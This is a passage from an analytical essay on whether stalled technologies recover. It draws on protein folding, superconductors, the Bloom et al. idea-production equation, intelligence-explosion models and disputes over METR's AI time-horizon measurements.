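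Predictions improved in the first few contests but improved little between 2002 and 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. In 2018 the best scores on hard proteins rose from about 40 to over 60. In 2020 AlphaFold2, a program from Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 across all its predictions. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the next best team stayed below 60. One assessor remarked that DeepMind was either close to solving the problem or cheating. As a test, Lupas's group asked for a prediction of a protein whose structure the group had failed for almost a decade to work out from its own measurements. With AlphaFold2's models, the group solved the structure easily.

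An observer in 2016 had two reasons not to give up on the goal. First, a protein's sequence fully specifies its structure, so the information needed for a prediction was there. Second, researchers had become better at predicting which amino acids touch, even while the main score stood still. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins can reveal which parts are in contact. Early attempts looked at one pair at a time and confused direct contacts with indirect links. From about 2010, researchers analysed all pairs together, which worked much better, and in 2017 they improved the results again with deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. The leading teams used such networks in 2018.

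There was other progress during the plateau. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, reported that automatic servers were approaching the accuracy of human teams.

Such signs are easier to spot afterwards, though. In the early 1990s, researchers had also been excited about threading, which fits a sequence onto known structures, but some of its apparent successes were "predictions" of structures that the predictors already knew. In 2016, contact prediction was one promising idea in a field where many others had disappointed. It made a breakthrough seem more likely, but gave little reason to expect one within four years.

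The contest has since reached another plateau. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report that scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. They attribute this to uncertainty in the laboratory measurements, which means most predictions are already about as good as the test can show. RNA predictions in the same contest also failed to improve between 2022 and 2024, but because no method works well yet. They remain very poor when no similar structure is known, probably because there are far fewer measured RNA structures to learn from.

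Even for proteins, whether the breakthrough has happened depends on what counts as one. Lupas and colleagues consider the prediction of most static structures solved, but they say the larger problem includes the path a protein takes as it folds and how it changes shape. AlphaFold2 addressed neither.

### Crewed altitude

The record for the farthest people have travelled from Earth has had two long plateaus. The first began in 1935, when a balloon reached about 22 kilometres, and ended in 1951, when a rocket-powered aircraft flew higher. Balloons need air to float in, so this was a clear case of a method nearing its limit. Rockets don't need air, and within twenty years people had travelled to the Moon.

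The second plateau began in 1970, when the crew of Apollo 13 passed behind the Moon at about 400,000 kilometres from Earth. AI Impacts found that the record still stood 53 years later, the longest plateau on its list. Rockets have carried uncrewed spacecraft far beyond the Moon, so this time neither the method nor the laws of physics stopped people from going farther. Governments lost interest in paying for crewed flights beyond Earth orbit, and there was no nearby destination past the Moon to aim for.

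An observer in 1970 who knew all this would have been right to think a crewed flight to Mars was physically possible, but should not have expected one within fifty years. Even when the limit on progress toward a goal is high, the goal can remain unreached for as long as nobody makes a serious attempt. A new distance record might also mean little, because a crewed spacecraft that passed slightly farther behind the Moon would end the plateau without bringing people much closer to reaching Mars.

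Dozens of teams kept working on protein prediction through the plateau, and the contest let them test new ideas regularly. The altitude record had neither that many teams working on it nor a regular test. The length of a plateau is therefore a poor guide to whether a breakthrough will come, unless we also know whether anyone was trying to end the plateau.

### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Before 1986, the record for that temperature had risen by an average of about 0.41 K a year. An important threshold was 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is a much cheaper coolant than the liquid helium that superconductors needed at the time. The record was about 23 K, so at that pace reaching 77 K would have taken more than 130 years.

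In 1986, physicists discovered a new family of superconductors, the copper oxides, and in 1987 they found one that worked at about 93 K. AI Impacts counts this jump as 140 years of progress at the previous rate. The earlier slow progress was reasonable evidence about the limits of metals and alloys, but very poor evidence about the limits of superconductors in general.

The record then rose quickly for a short time and plateaued from 1988 to 2015. Hydrogen compounds raised it to about 203 K in 2015 and about 250 K in 2019, but only at more than a million times atmospheric pressure. Physicists have disputed several later claims of superconductivity near room temperature, and the journal *Nature* retracted two of the papers that made them.

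Whether the plateau ended in 2015 depends on the goal. It did for a physicist who wants to know how warm any superconductor can be. An engineer who wants to make power cables needs a material that works at ordinary pressure, and at that pressure the copper oxides remained the best materials for decades. The engineer could reasonably regard the hydrogen compounds as encouraging evidence about what is physically possible, but they did not bring the cables much closer.

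### The plateaus people remember

Error-correcting codes, matrix multiplication, protein structures and superconductors are persuasive examples of stalled fields that recovered, but they are well known largely because they recovered. Few people write the history of a technology that slowed down in 1950 and never improved again, and people may eventually stop measuring its progress.

Remembering recoveries more often than failures can badly distort people's estimates of the odds. Suppose that 100 technologies stall and 30 of them recover. If people remember nine in ten of the recoveries and one in ten of the failures, they will remember 27 recoveries and 7 failures. Judging from memory, they would put a stalled technology's chance of recovering at 79 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

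The plateaus that AI Impacts collected may show this effect. Three of its 11 series (tractors, locomotives and steam plants) come from a 1981 book by Sahal, and 2 of their 5 plateaus ended within the data. The other eight come from AI Impacts' own search for technologies with large jumps, and 11 of their 13 plateaus ended. The samples are small, and Sahal's series stop by 1970, which gave their plateaus less time to end. Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect if searching for jumps mostly finds technologies that recovered. An ordinary stalled technology is probably less likely to recover than the full list's rate of 13 in 18 suggests.

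When a successor replaces an old method, people also tend to assume that the old method had reached its limit, even if it could have gone much further. Henderson's point about X-ray lithography suggests that if the industry had abandoned optical machines in the 1980s, textbooks might still present the false limit of 1.44 microns as a true one. This bias makes the limits of methods look more predictable than they are, while forgetting failures makes goals look easier to reach.

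In a fairer test, researchers would select technologies that had stalled by some past date, such as 1980, without regard to what happened next. They would then follow all of them to the present, including the forgotten ones. They would also need to set a threshold for each technology in advance, so that a trivial new record did not count as a recovery.

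## Slower per year or slower per unit of effort

Charts of yearly progress look nearly flat for both the crewed altitude record after 1970, when hardly anyone was trying to break it, and protein structure prediction before 2018, when dozens of teams were working on it. To tell such cases apart, a forecaster needs to know how much work went into each year's progress and how much progress a given amount of work normally produces.

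### The idea-production equation

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb offer the best-known rule. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their *research productivity*, the growth that each researcher produces. They then let research productivity fall as the technology improves:

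growth rate of A = α × S × A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant that sets the units, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth each researcher produces, and if β is 3, doubling A cuts that growth to an eighth.

A short rearrangement shows what the equation implies. The growth rate of A^β is β times the growth rate of A, so A^β increases by αβS each year. Adding up the years gives

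A^β = (starting value of A)^β + αβ × (total effort so far)

The level of the technology therefore depends on the total effort people have spent on it, and time matters only insofar as people add to that total.

If effort per year stays constant, total effort grows in proportion to time, so A eventually grows like time to the power 1/β. A has no ceiling, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling, approaching 1/(βt) after t years. If β is above 1, the absolute yearly gains in A shrink too. If β is below 1, they keep rising even as the percentage growth rate falls.

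If effort grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at n/β. At that rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises. If A grew faster, productivity would fall faster than effort rose and growth would slow, whereas growth would speed up if A grew more slowly.

Suppose better technology does more of the research, so that research effort S rises with the level of technology A according to S = A^φ. The growth rate is then α × A^(φ − β). Progress accelerates if φ is greater than β, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if φ is smaller.

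The table applies the equation to a hypothetical technology with β = 1, a starting level of 1 and initial growth of 10 per cent a year. In the last row, effort shrinks.

| Research effort | Growth in year 10 | Growth in year 20 | Growth in year 40 | Level in year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 3.3% | 2% | 5 |
| Grows 10% a year | 10% | 10% | 10% | 55 |
| Rises with the technology, φ = 0.5 | 6.7% | 5% | 3.3% | 9 |
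| Rises with the technology, φ = 1.2 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 50% | 3,125 |
| Shrinks 10% a year | 2.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.98 |

In the last row, the technology can never pass 2 because the total effort ever spent on it is finite. The equation would allow a higher level with more effort.

The equation assumes no natural ceiling, since A^(−β) never reaches zero. A good fit to a technology's record therefore does not prove that the technology is unlimited, just as a good logistic fit does not prove that it has a limit.

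### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and his colleagues estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, and compared it with progress in several fields. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. The pace held from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

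With these figures, β is about 0.19. Effort that rises eighteenfold in 43 years grows by about 6.7 per cent a year, and steady growth equals n/β, so β is 6.7/35. Ideas for better chips therefore got harder to find only slowly relative to how much chips improved. Research productivity fell so much because chips improved about a millionfold.

Scott Alexander describes the crop results in his 2018 Slate Star Codex post *Is Science Slowing Down?* Research on crops grew by a factor of between 6 and 24, depending on the measure, while soybean yields kept growing at about 1 per cent a year and the growth of corn yields, at around 3 per cent, seemed to decline. In medicine, the economists counted the years of life saved by falling death rates, and found that research productivity fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers.

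For the US economy as a whole, they measured progress by *total factor productivity*, the growth in output that additional labour and capital don't explain. By that measure, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, and the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. If that rate is about 2 per cent a year, β is roughly 2.7, far higher than for chips.

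### Disputes over the measurements

The most detailed criticism comes from Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* They first question how the study defines an idea. The same data show chip researchers becoming 18 times less productive if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. *Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on an earlier version of Bloom et al's study, also asks why the percentage version should be the benchmark.

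According to Slate Star Codex, Michael Webb argued that a new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller in one dimension allows 5 per cent more of them on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. That is a good reason to measure improvements in chips as percentages, though it may not apply to crops or medicine.

This part of the dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems. The percentage gain per researcher varies as A^(−β) and the gain in transistors per researcher varies as A^(1 − β), so when β is between 0 and 1, the first falls and the second rises as A grows. "Harder to find" and "easier to find" can therefore describe the same equation, which predicts the same number of transistors next year either way.

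The complaint about inconsistency is more serious. Bloom and colleagues say they define ideas as things that cause exponential growth, but in medicine they counted years of life instead, because life expectancy had risen in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues point out that choosing the unit so that past output looks steady decides the result in advance, because steady output divided by a growing number of researchers must show falling productivity. When they recalculated the medical result in percentages, productivity fell by a factor of 1.9, and with a logarithmic definition it rose by a factor of 1.2.

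They also object to total factor productivity as a measure, which fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982. In the same years the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 per cent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Recessions distort the measure much less over seventy years than over nine. But it also leaves out most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia, however long the period.

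Researchers are also hard to count. Bloom and colleagues' own narrower count, which leaves out chip companies' work on other things, gives an eightfold increase in effort instead of eighteenfold. Guzey and colleagues halve the eightfold figure to exclude semiconductor research on products other than chips, divide it by four for a supposed decline in the average researcher's talent, and halve it again for bureaucracy in ageing firms, which turns the increase into a decrease. They make these adjustments only to show how fragile the figure is, and say they find it implausible that effort per doubling really stayed constant. Using the eightfold count, which doesn't depend on their guesses, lowers β for chips from 0.19 to about 0.14.

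### Constant progress as the normal case

Alexander accepts the pattern but doubts that it is a problem. He argues that constant progress from exponentially growing effort should be the null hypothesis, because progress in proportion to effort would have led to absurd results. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 per cent a year. If gains in life expectancy had risen in proportion to the number of medical researchers, people would have become immortal during the baby boom.

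He favors the explanation that the easy discoveries have been used up. A man examining his own urine discovered phosphorus in the 1670s, whereas discovering element 117 took a particle accelerator, a nuclear reactor and an international collaboration. He also considers whether only a few outstanding researchers matter, or whether universities have become worse at supporting research. But he sees the same pattern in marathon records and thinks it would extend back to ancient Greece, and neither of these explanations can account for that.

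This fits the second case of the equation, in which growing effort and falling productivity cancel out. Alexander concedes that showing the alternative to be absurd doesn't explain why the two should balance. The equation at least partly explains it, because growth moves towards n/β whether it starts above or below that rate.

At the conference where he made this argument, someone objected that science must then stagnate, since the number of researchers cannot grow exponentially forever. Alexander replied that people who declare a steady trend impossible to continue have a very bad record, as with Moore's law in 1970. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of an end, but it doesn't answer the objection. If the trend stayed steady because effort kept growing, we can infer little from it about what happens once effort stops growing.

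### Three causes of one slowdown

Moore's law shows how much could depend on effort. If chip research had stayed at its 1971 level, then with the β calculated above, growth would have fallen from 35 per cent a year to about 9 per cent by 2014, and the doubling time would have risen from two years to almost eight. The number of transistors on a chip would have risen about 1,200-fold, compared with roughly 3 million-fold at the steady pace. Someone looking only at the transistor counts would have seen a long slowdown and might have fitted an S-curve to it, even though the equation that produced the slowdown has no ceiling.

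| Cause of the slowdown | Research effort | Gain per unit of effort | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems became harder than the trend implied | Still growing | Falls faster than before, for the same improvement | More slowing, even with more money, and possibly a nearby limit |
| Budgets stopped growing | Flat | Falls as it did before | Ever slower progress, which faster growth in budgets would speed up again |
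| People lost interest | Shrinking | Falls as before, or hardly changes | A plateau that may be far below any limit and could last indefinitely |

To find out whether progress has slowed per unit of effort or only per year, a forecaster can plot research effort over the same years as the performance record. Effort can be measured by the number of researchers, spending adjusted for wages, or, for AI, the computing power ("compute") that developers use. The forecaster divides each year's percentage growth in performance by that year's effort to get research productivity, then checks whether productivity falls more for a given improvement in the technology than it did before the slowdown.

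In the example with flat effort, research productivity falls about fourfold while transistor counts rise 1,200-fold, as expected from β. If effort had instead grown eighteenfold and growth had still fallen to 9 per cent, productivity would have fallen about seventyfold. If the chips had improved no more than in the first example, ideas would be getting harder to find much faster than the earlier trend implied, and that would be evidence of a limit.

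This check can mislead. Research often produces results years later, so a cut in effort may not slow progress for some time. Different measures of effort can diverge, for example when a laboratory doubles its computing power but hires nobody. Companies may also lose interest in a field because its problems have become harder and they no longer expect results. A forecaster who attributed the whole slowdown to their departure would then overlook the increased difficulty that led them to leave.

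Even a real fall in research productivity doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are running out. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* compares science to a car that may have turned onto a rougher road or may need engine repairs, and recommends checking the engine before choosing an explanation. Research productivity could fall because problems have become harder or because institutions have become worse, but people might be able to fix the institutions.

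### Diminishing returns and the intelligence explosion

The third case of the equation is central to the argument over an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines.

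In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives falling research productivity as one of his main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires self-improving systems to sustain very rapid growth for a long time, but good ideas generally become harder to find. Even Moore's law, perhaps the most impressive example of sustained technological growth, needed an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Each generation of AI would likewise face harder problems than the last, so its improvements might well shrink. Thorstad also cites fields such as computer chess, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains.

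The conclusion drawn from the chess example depends on the unit used to measure progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) discusses such claims. Researchers usually measure chess strength in Elo points, which are logarithms of the odds of winning, so a steady rise in Elo is the same as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. It is unclear which description is more natural.

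Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but the argument against an explosion works only if β is at least as large as φ. Universities and companies supplied the researchers who improved chips, and better chips did not automatically produce more researchers. Once AI does the research, an improvement that lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers doubles the research effort, so φ is 1 in this simple case. The estimated β of 0.19 for chips would then imply acceleration, while the estimate of 2.7 for the whole economy would imply a slowdown. Thorstad's Moore's law example is therefore better evidence for his premise that ideas get harder to find than for his conclusion.

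In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) make this reply with a simple model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. In the first scenario below, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, and in the second, one and a half times as many.

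| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, first scenario | Months taken | Papers needed, second scenario | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Both scenarios have diminishing returns. Progress slows in the first because the work per doubling more than doubles each time, and it accelerates in the second because the work grows more slowly than the workforce. If the second pattern held without limit, infinitely many doublings would occur within eight months. The authors expect physical limits to slow progress before then.

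### Estimates of the feedback

Eth and Davidson express the balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Once a technology is far above its starting level, *r* is 1/β, so an *r* above 1 means acceleration when φ is 1. The table gives central estimates of *r* by Epoch, an AI research group, and the β each implies.

| Field | r | Implied β |
|---|---|---|
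| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.3 |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight of these, but its plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 spans the threshold. They adjust upwards because the figures leave out both improvements made after a model's main training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency gains. That brings their best guess for current AI software to between 1 and 4.

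All of this software progress happened while computing power was growing rapidly, which let researchers run more and larger experiments. If hardware stopped improving, a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit progress long before a shortage of AI researchers did, unless more efficient software made the experiments need less computing power. Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware. They consider an explosion under that condition "at least decently likely", but are not confident either way.

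I think their reply shows that we can't conclude from falling research productivity that there will be no explosion, but it doesn't establish that one would happen. The threshold lies well inside the final range, and the adjustments used to reach that range, some as large as a factor of two, are largely judgement. The value of r must also fall towards zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

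Even a slowing feedback loop could bring a great deal of progress. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, each doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the one before. Software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year, so diminishing returns could eventually slow progress greatly, but too late to prevent a dramatic change.

### Generation time

In the equation, any feedback with φ above β produces a vertical asymptote, meaning that the technology passes every finite level before a certain date. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If A's yearly increase were instead proportional to A × log A, its growth rate would keep rising and eventually exceed that of any exponential, but A would remain finite at every date.

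His more important argument concerns the *generation time*, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, such as designing and training a successor model. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but real AI systems improve in steps. If every step takes at least a week, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so there can be no vertical asymptote, however large the steps become.

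An asymptote therefore requires that the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and that the gains add up to more than any fixed amount. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on form the harmonic series, which has no finite total, so there is no asymptote even if each step multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth step instead takes 1/n^1.01, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n at the nth step is enough to produce an asymptote.

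Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, but the improvements soon run out if the model stays the same. Better training takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He therefore expects that if growth does become faster than exponential, it probably won't have an asymptote.

Suppose that, in the accelerating scenario in Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling takes one trip around the loop and no trip can take less than a month. The first three doublings still take 4.6 months, but each later one takes a month. The asymptote at eight months disappears, but the software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient within the first year.

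Ord describes a possible sequence in which AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then speeds up as automation shortens the time between generations, becomes exponential again, at a faster rate, once that time reaches its minimum, and flattens only when the technology nears its ceiling. So the growth rate could stop rising while the technology was still far from its ceiling.

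Measurements taken along the way cannot settle which path AI is on. If growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months continued in the same pattern, A would grow like exp(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never have a vertical asymptote, even though the early months might look like the start of a run to infinity. Slow growth can also precede faster growth. Ord would still count returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion and returns below it as some evidence against. He also recommends tracking how those returns change and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

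## The dispute over a slowdown in AI

People who disagree about whether AI progress is slowing down or speeding up are often measuring the same models differently. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50 to 90 per cent in one year and to 98 per cent in the next. Its yearly gain has dropped from 40 points to 8, but its error rate has fallen fivefold each year, from 50 to 10 per cent and then to 2. Because no score can exceed 100 per cent, gains in points must shrink near the top however fast the technology improves.

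### Small errors and long tasks

The choice of scale matters most for tasks with many steps in which any mistake is fatal. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it completes with probability s is therefore

ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50 per cent, this gives the following lengths.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
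|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |

Measured by accuracy, the second gain is a tenth the size of the first, even though the length of task grows tenfold both times.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula and argued that tests made of short questions can hide progress on long tasks. It then tested language models on a chore that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of those words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total.

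In one experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested two families of models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The models got one word per turn and had to update a running total without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time, so a one-step test would have shown hardly any difference between them. Yet the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. The researchers declined to call this a law because they had tested at most four sizes per family.

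In another experiment, the researchers let leading models reason before answering and tested how many words each could add up in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. The last column of the table gives the accuracy per step that would produce each result, calculated by working backwards from the formula.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
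| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Their own results contradict the first assumption. The best model in the single-word experiment was nearly perfect on the first step but fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per step, that would have taken 69 turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the model's earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new mistakes the model made, and making models bigger did not help. Models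 trained to reason before answering did not have this problem.

Real tasks fit the formula less well. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research non-profit METR, describes GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task were a chain of steps that were equally likely to fail, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on each one. Something other than length must make some of the tasks much harder for the model.

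If accuracy could never exceed 99.9 per cent, the formula also implies that no model could complete more than 693 steps half the time. Shrinking gains in accuracy can therefore accompany rapid growth in task length only as long as the error rate keeps falling by similar proportions.

### Scaling laws and the reports of late 2024

Researchers call the power laws behind language models' diminishing returns *scaling laws*. One of them relates a model's error at predicting the next word of a text to the computing power, C, that goes into training it:

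error ≈ a × C^(−k)

Here a and k are constants. (Fuller versions add a term for the error that no model could avoid.) In 2020, OpenAI measured k at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. An 11 per cent cut therefore costs an extra $9 million for a developer starting from a $1 million training run, and an extra $9 billion for one starting from a $1 billion run.

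In November 2024, several news organisations reported that the newest large models had improved less than their developers had hoped. Sumner's post about a lull in AI appeared the same month. Many people concluded that making models bigger had stopped working, and some thought AI in general was levelling off.

But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available *reasoning model*, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Other companies soon followed. Progress then sped up by most measures, including METR's *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months after March 2025, when METR published its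 first paper on the subject.

The reports of a slowdown may well have been right about the existing method, but they were a poor guide to AI as a whole because a second method was already adding to the first. A forecaster in November 2024 could have known this, whereas an observer of matrix multiplication before October 2026 knew of no method that would succeed the existing one.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

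To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and times them. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent. METR's 2025 paper found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper predicted that, if the trend continued, AI would within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month.

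Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint, so by their account growth had already begun to slow. METR had rejected such a curve because it saw no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different predicted ceilings.

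The two groups reached different results partly because they measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which comes close to minimising proportional errors. Suppose a curve gives 7 minutes for a model whose true horizon is 4, and 157 minutes for one whose true horizon is 137. The first error is much larger as a proportion of the true horizon, 75 per cent against 15, but the second is nearly seven times as large in minutes. Both methods square the errors, so the second counts 44 times as much as the first when errors are measured in minutes.

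A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and the years in which horizons rose from seconds to a few minutes hardly affect it. According to *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a post on LessWrong, the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The apparent bend in the curve depended heavily on those tasks.

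Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The difference is not decisive, because METR's curve would have an error of 340 if it missed one model by 71 minutes and matched the other 14 exactly. METR also did not choose its curve to minimize this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Their second model is more interesting. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two abilities:

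horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

*Base* is what a model can do without training in reasoning, *reasoning* is what that training adds, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Each ability follows its own logistic curve. In the fit, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

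Because the contributions multiply, progress can look exponential even if every method has a ceiling. While base ability was levelling off, reasoning was on the steep part of its curve and kept the product rising. Ge and colleagues prove for a simplified case that a series of such curves, spaced evenly in time, keeps the product growing until the last one levels off. Continued growth then depends on further breakthroughs of similar size. This resembles Foster's succession of S-curves, except that each new method multiplies the old one instead of replacing it. The data cannot show whether another breakthrough is coming, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field.

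The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis. They had too few AI models to test their forecasts on data not used to fit the curves, their statistical models have more parameters than METR's, and nobody has confirmed that the two abilities multiply. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than offer a rigorous one of their own. A conference version with nearly the same abstract has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

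### The models that followed

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the first sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value on 6 June 2025. GPT-5 came out two months later, and METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The fitted curve was still rising and passed close to the recent models, so its value in June must have been below 2 hours 17 minutes, and its ceiling below about 4.6 hours.

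New measurements cast doubt on the ceiling almost immediately. The 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added in December 2025 with a horizon of about five hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which has a corrected horizon estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines how much that estimate depends on the method. The table converts the paper's percentages into hours where necessary.

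| Assumption | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 (hours) |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12.0 |
| The model never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes | 9 |
| Correcting for errors in the task lengths | about 8.4, possibly as low as 4.8 |
| Other reasonable curves for the success rate | as low as 7.8 |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 |

The second row is odd because a better record produces a shorter horizon. When a model occasionally fails very easy tasks, METR's method fits a shallower curve, which crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. The last row is lower mainly because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a handful of public research tasks. METR asked Anthropic, the model's developer, which said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

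Each of these figures is above the 4.6-hour ceiling, but the comparison is rough because METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which raised some estimates, including GPT-5's. If we allow for this by raising the ceiling by half, to about 7 hours, the lowest figures in the table no longer clearly exceed it.

A later model strengthens the case. METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, but even the lower end of the interval is above the more generous ceiling.

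Astral Codex Ten put the Wharton team's forecast first in a mock hall of fame for mistaken sigmoids, ahead of official forecasts that repeatedly expected solar power to level off. That is a little harsh, because the team said it was not making a rigorous forecast, and its second model allowed rapid growth until mid-2026. The exponential the team criticised was also too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes would have given about four hours by February 2026, a third of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

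The failed prediction shows that this particular ceiling was very probably wrong, but there could still be a higher one. A ceiling at 50 hours, for example, would be compatible with all these estimates and would still keep AI from completing tasks that take a month.

Still, if a three-hour horizon for Opus 4.6 would have counted as evidence for a plateau, then by conservation of expected evidence, the actual result should count against one. How much it should change forecasters' minds depends on where they expected the plateau. Someone who expected progress to stop at a few hours has to revise that view drastically, while someone who expected it to stop at several hundred hours has learned very little about where the plateau is.

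### How much METR's data can settle

One of the time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR, warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. The shortage of long tasks is a large part of the problem. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. None is longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It found that only four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

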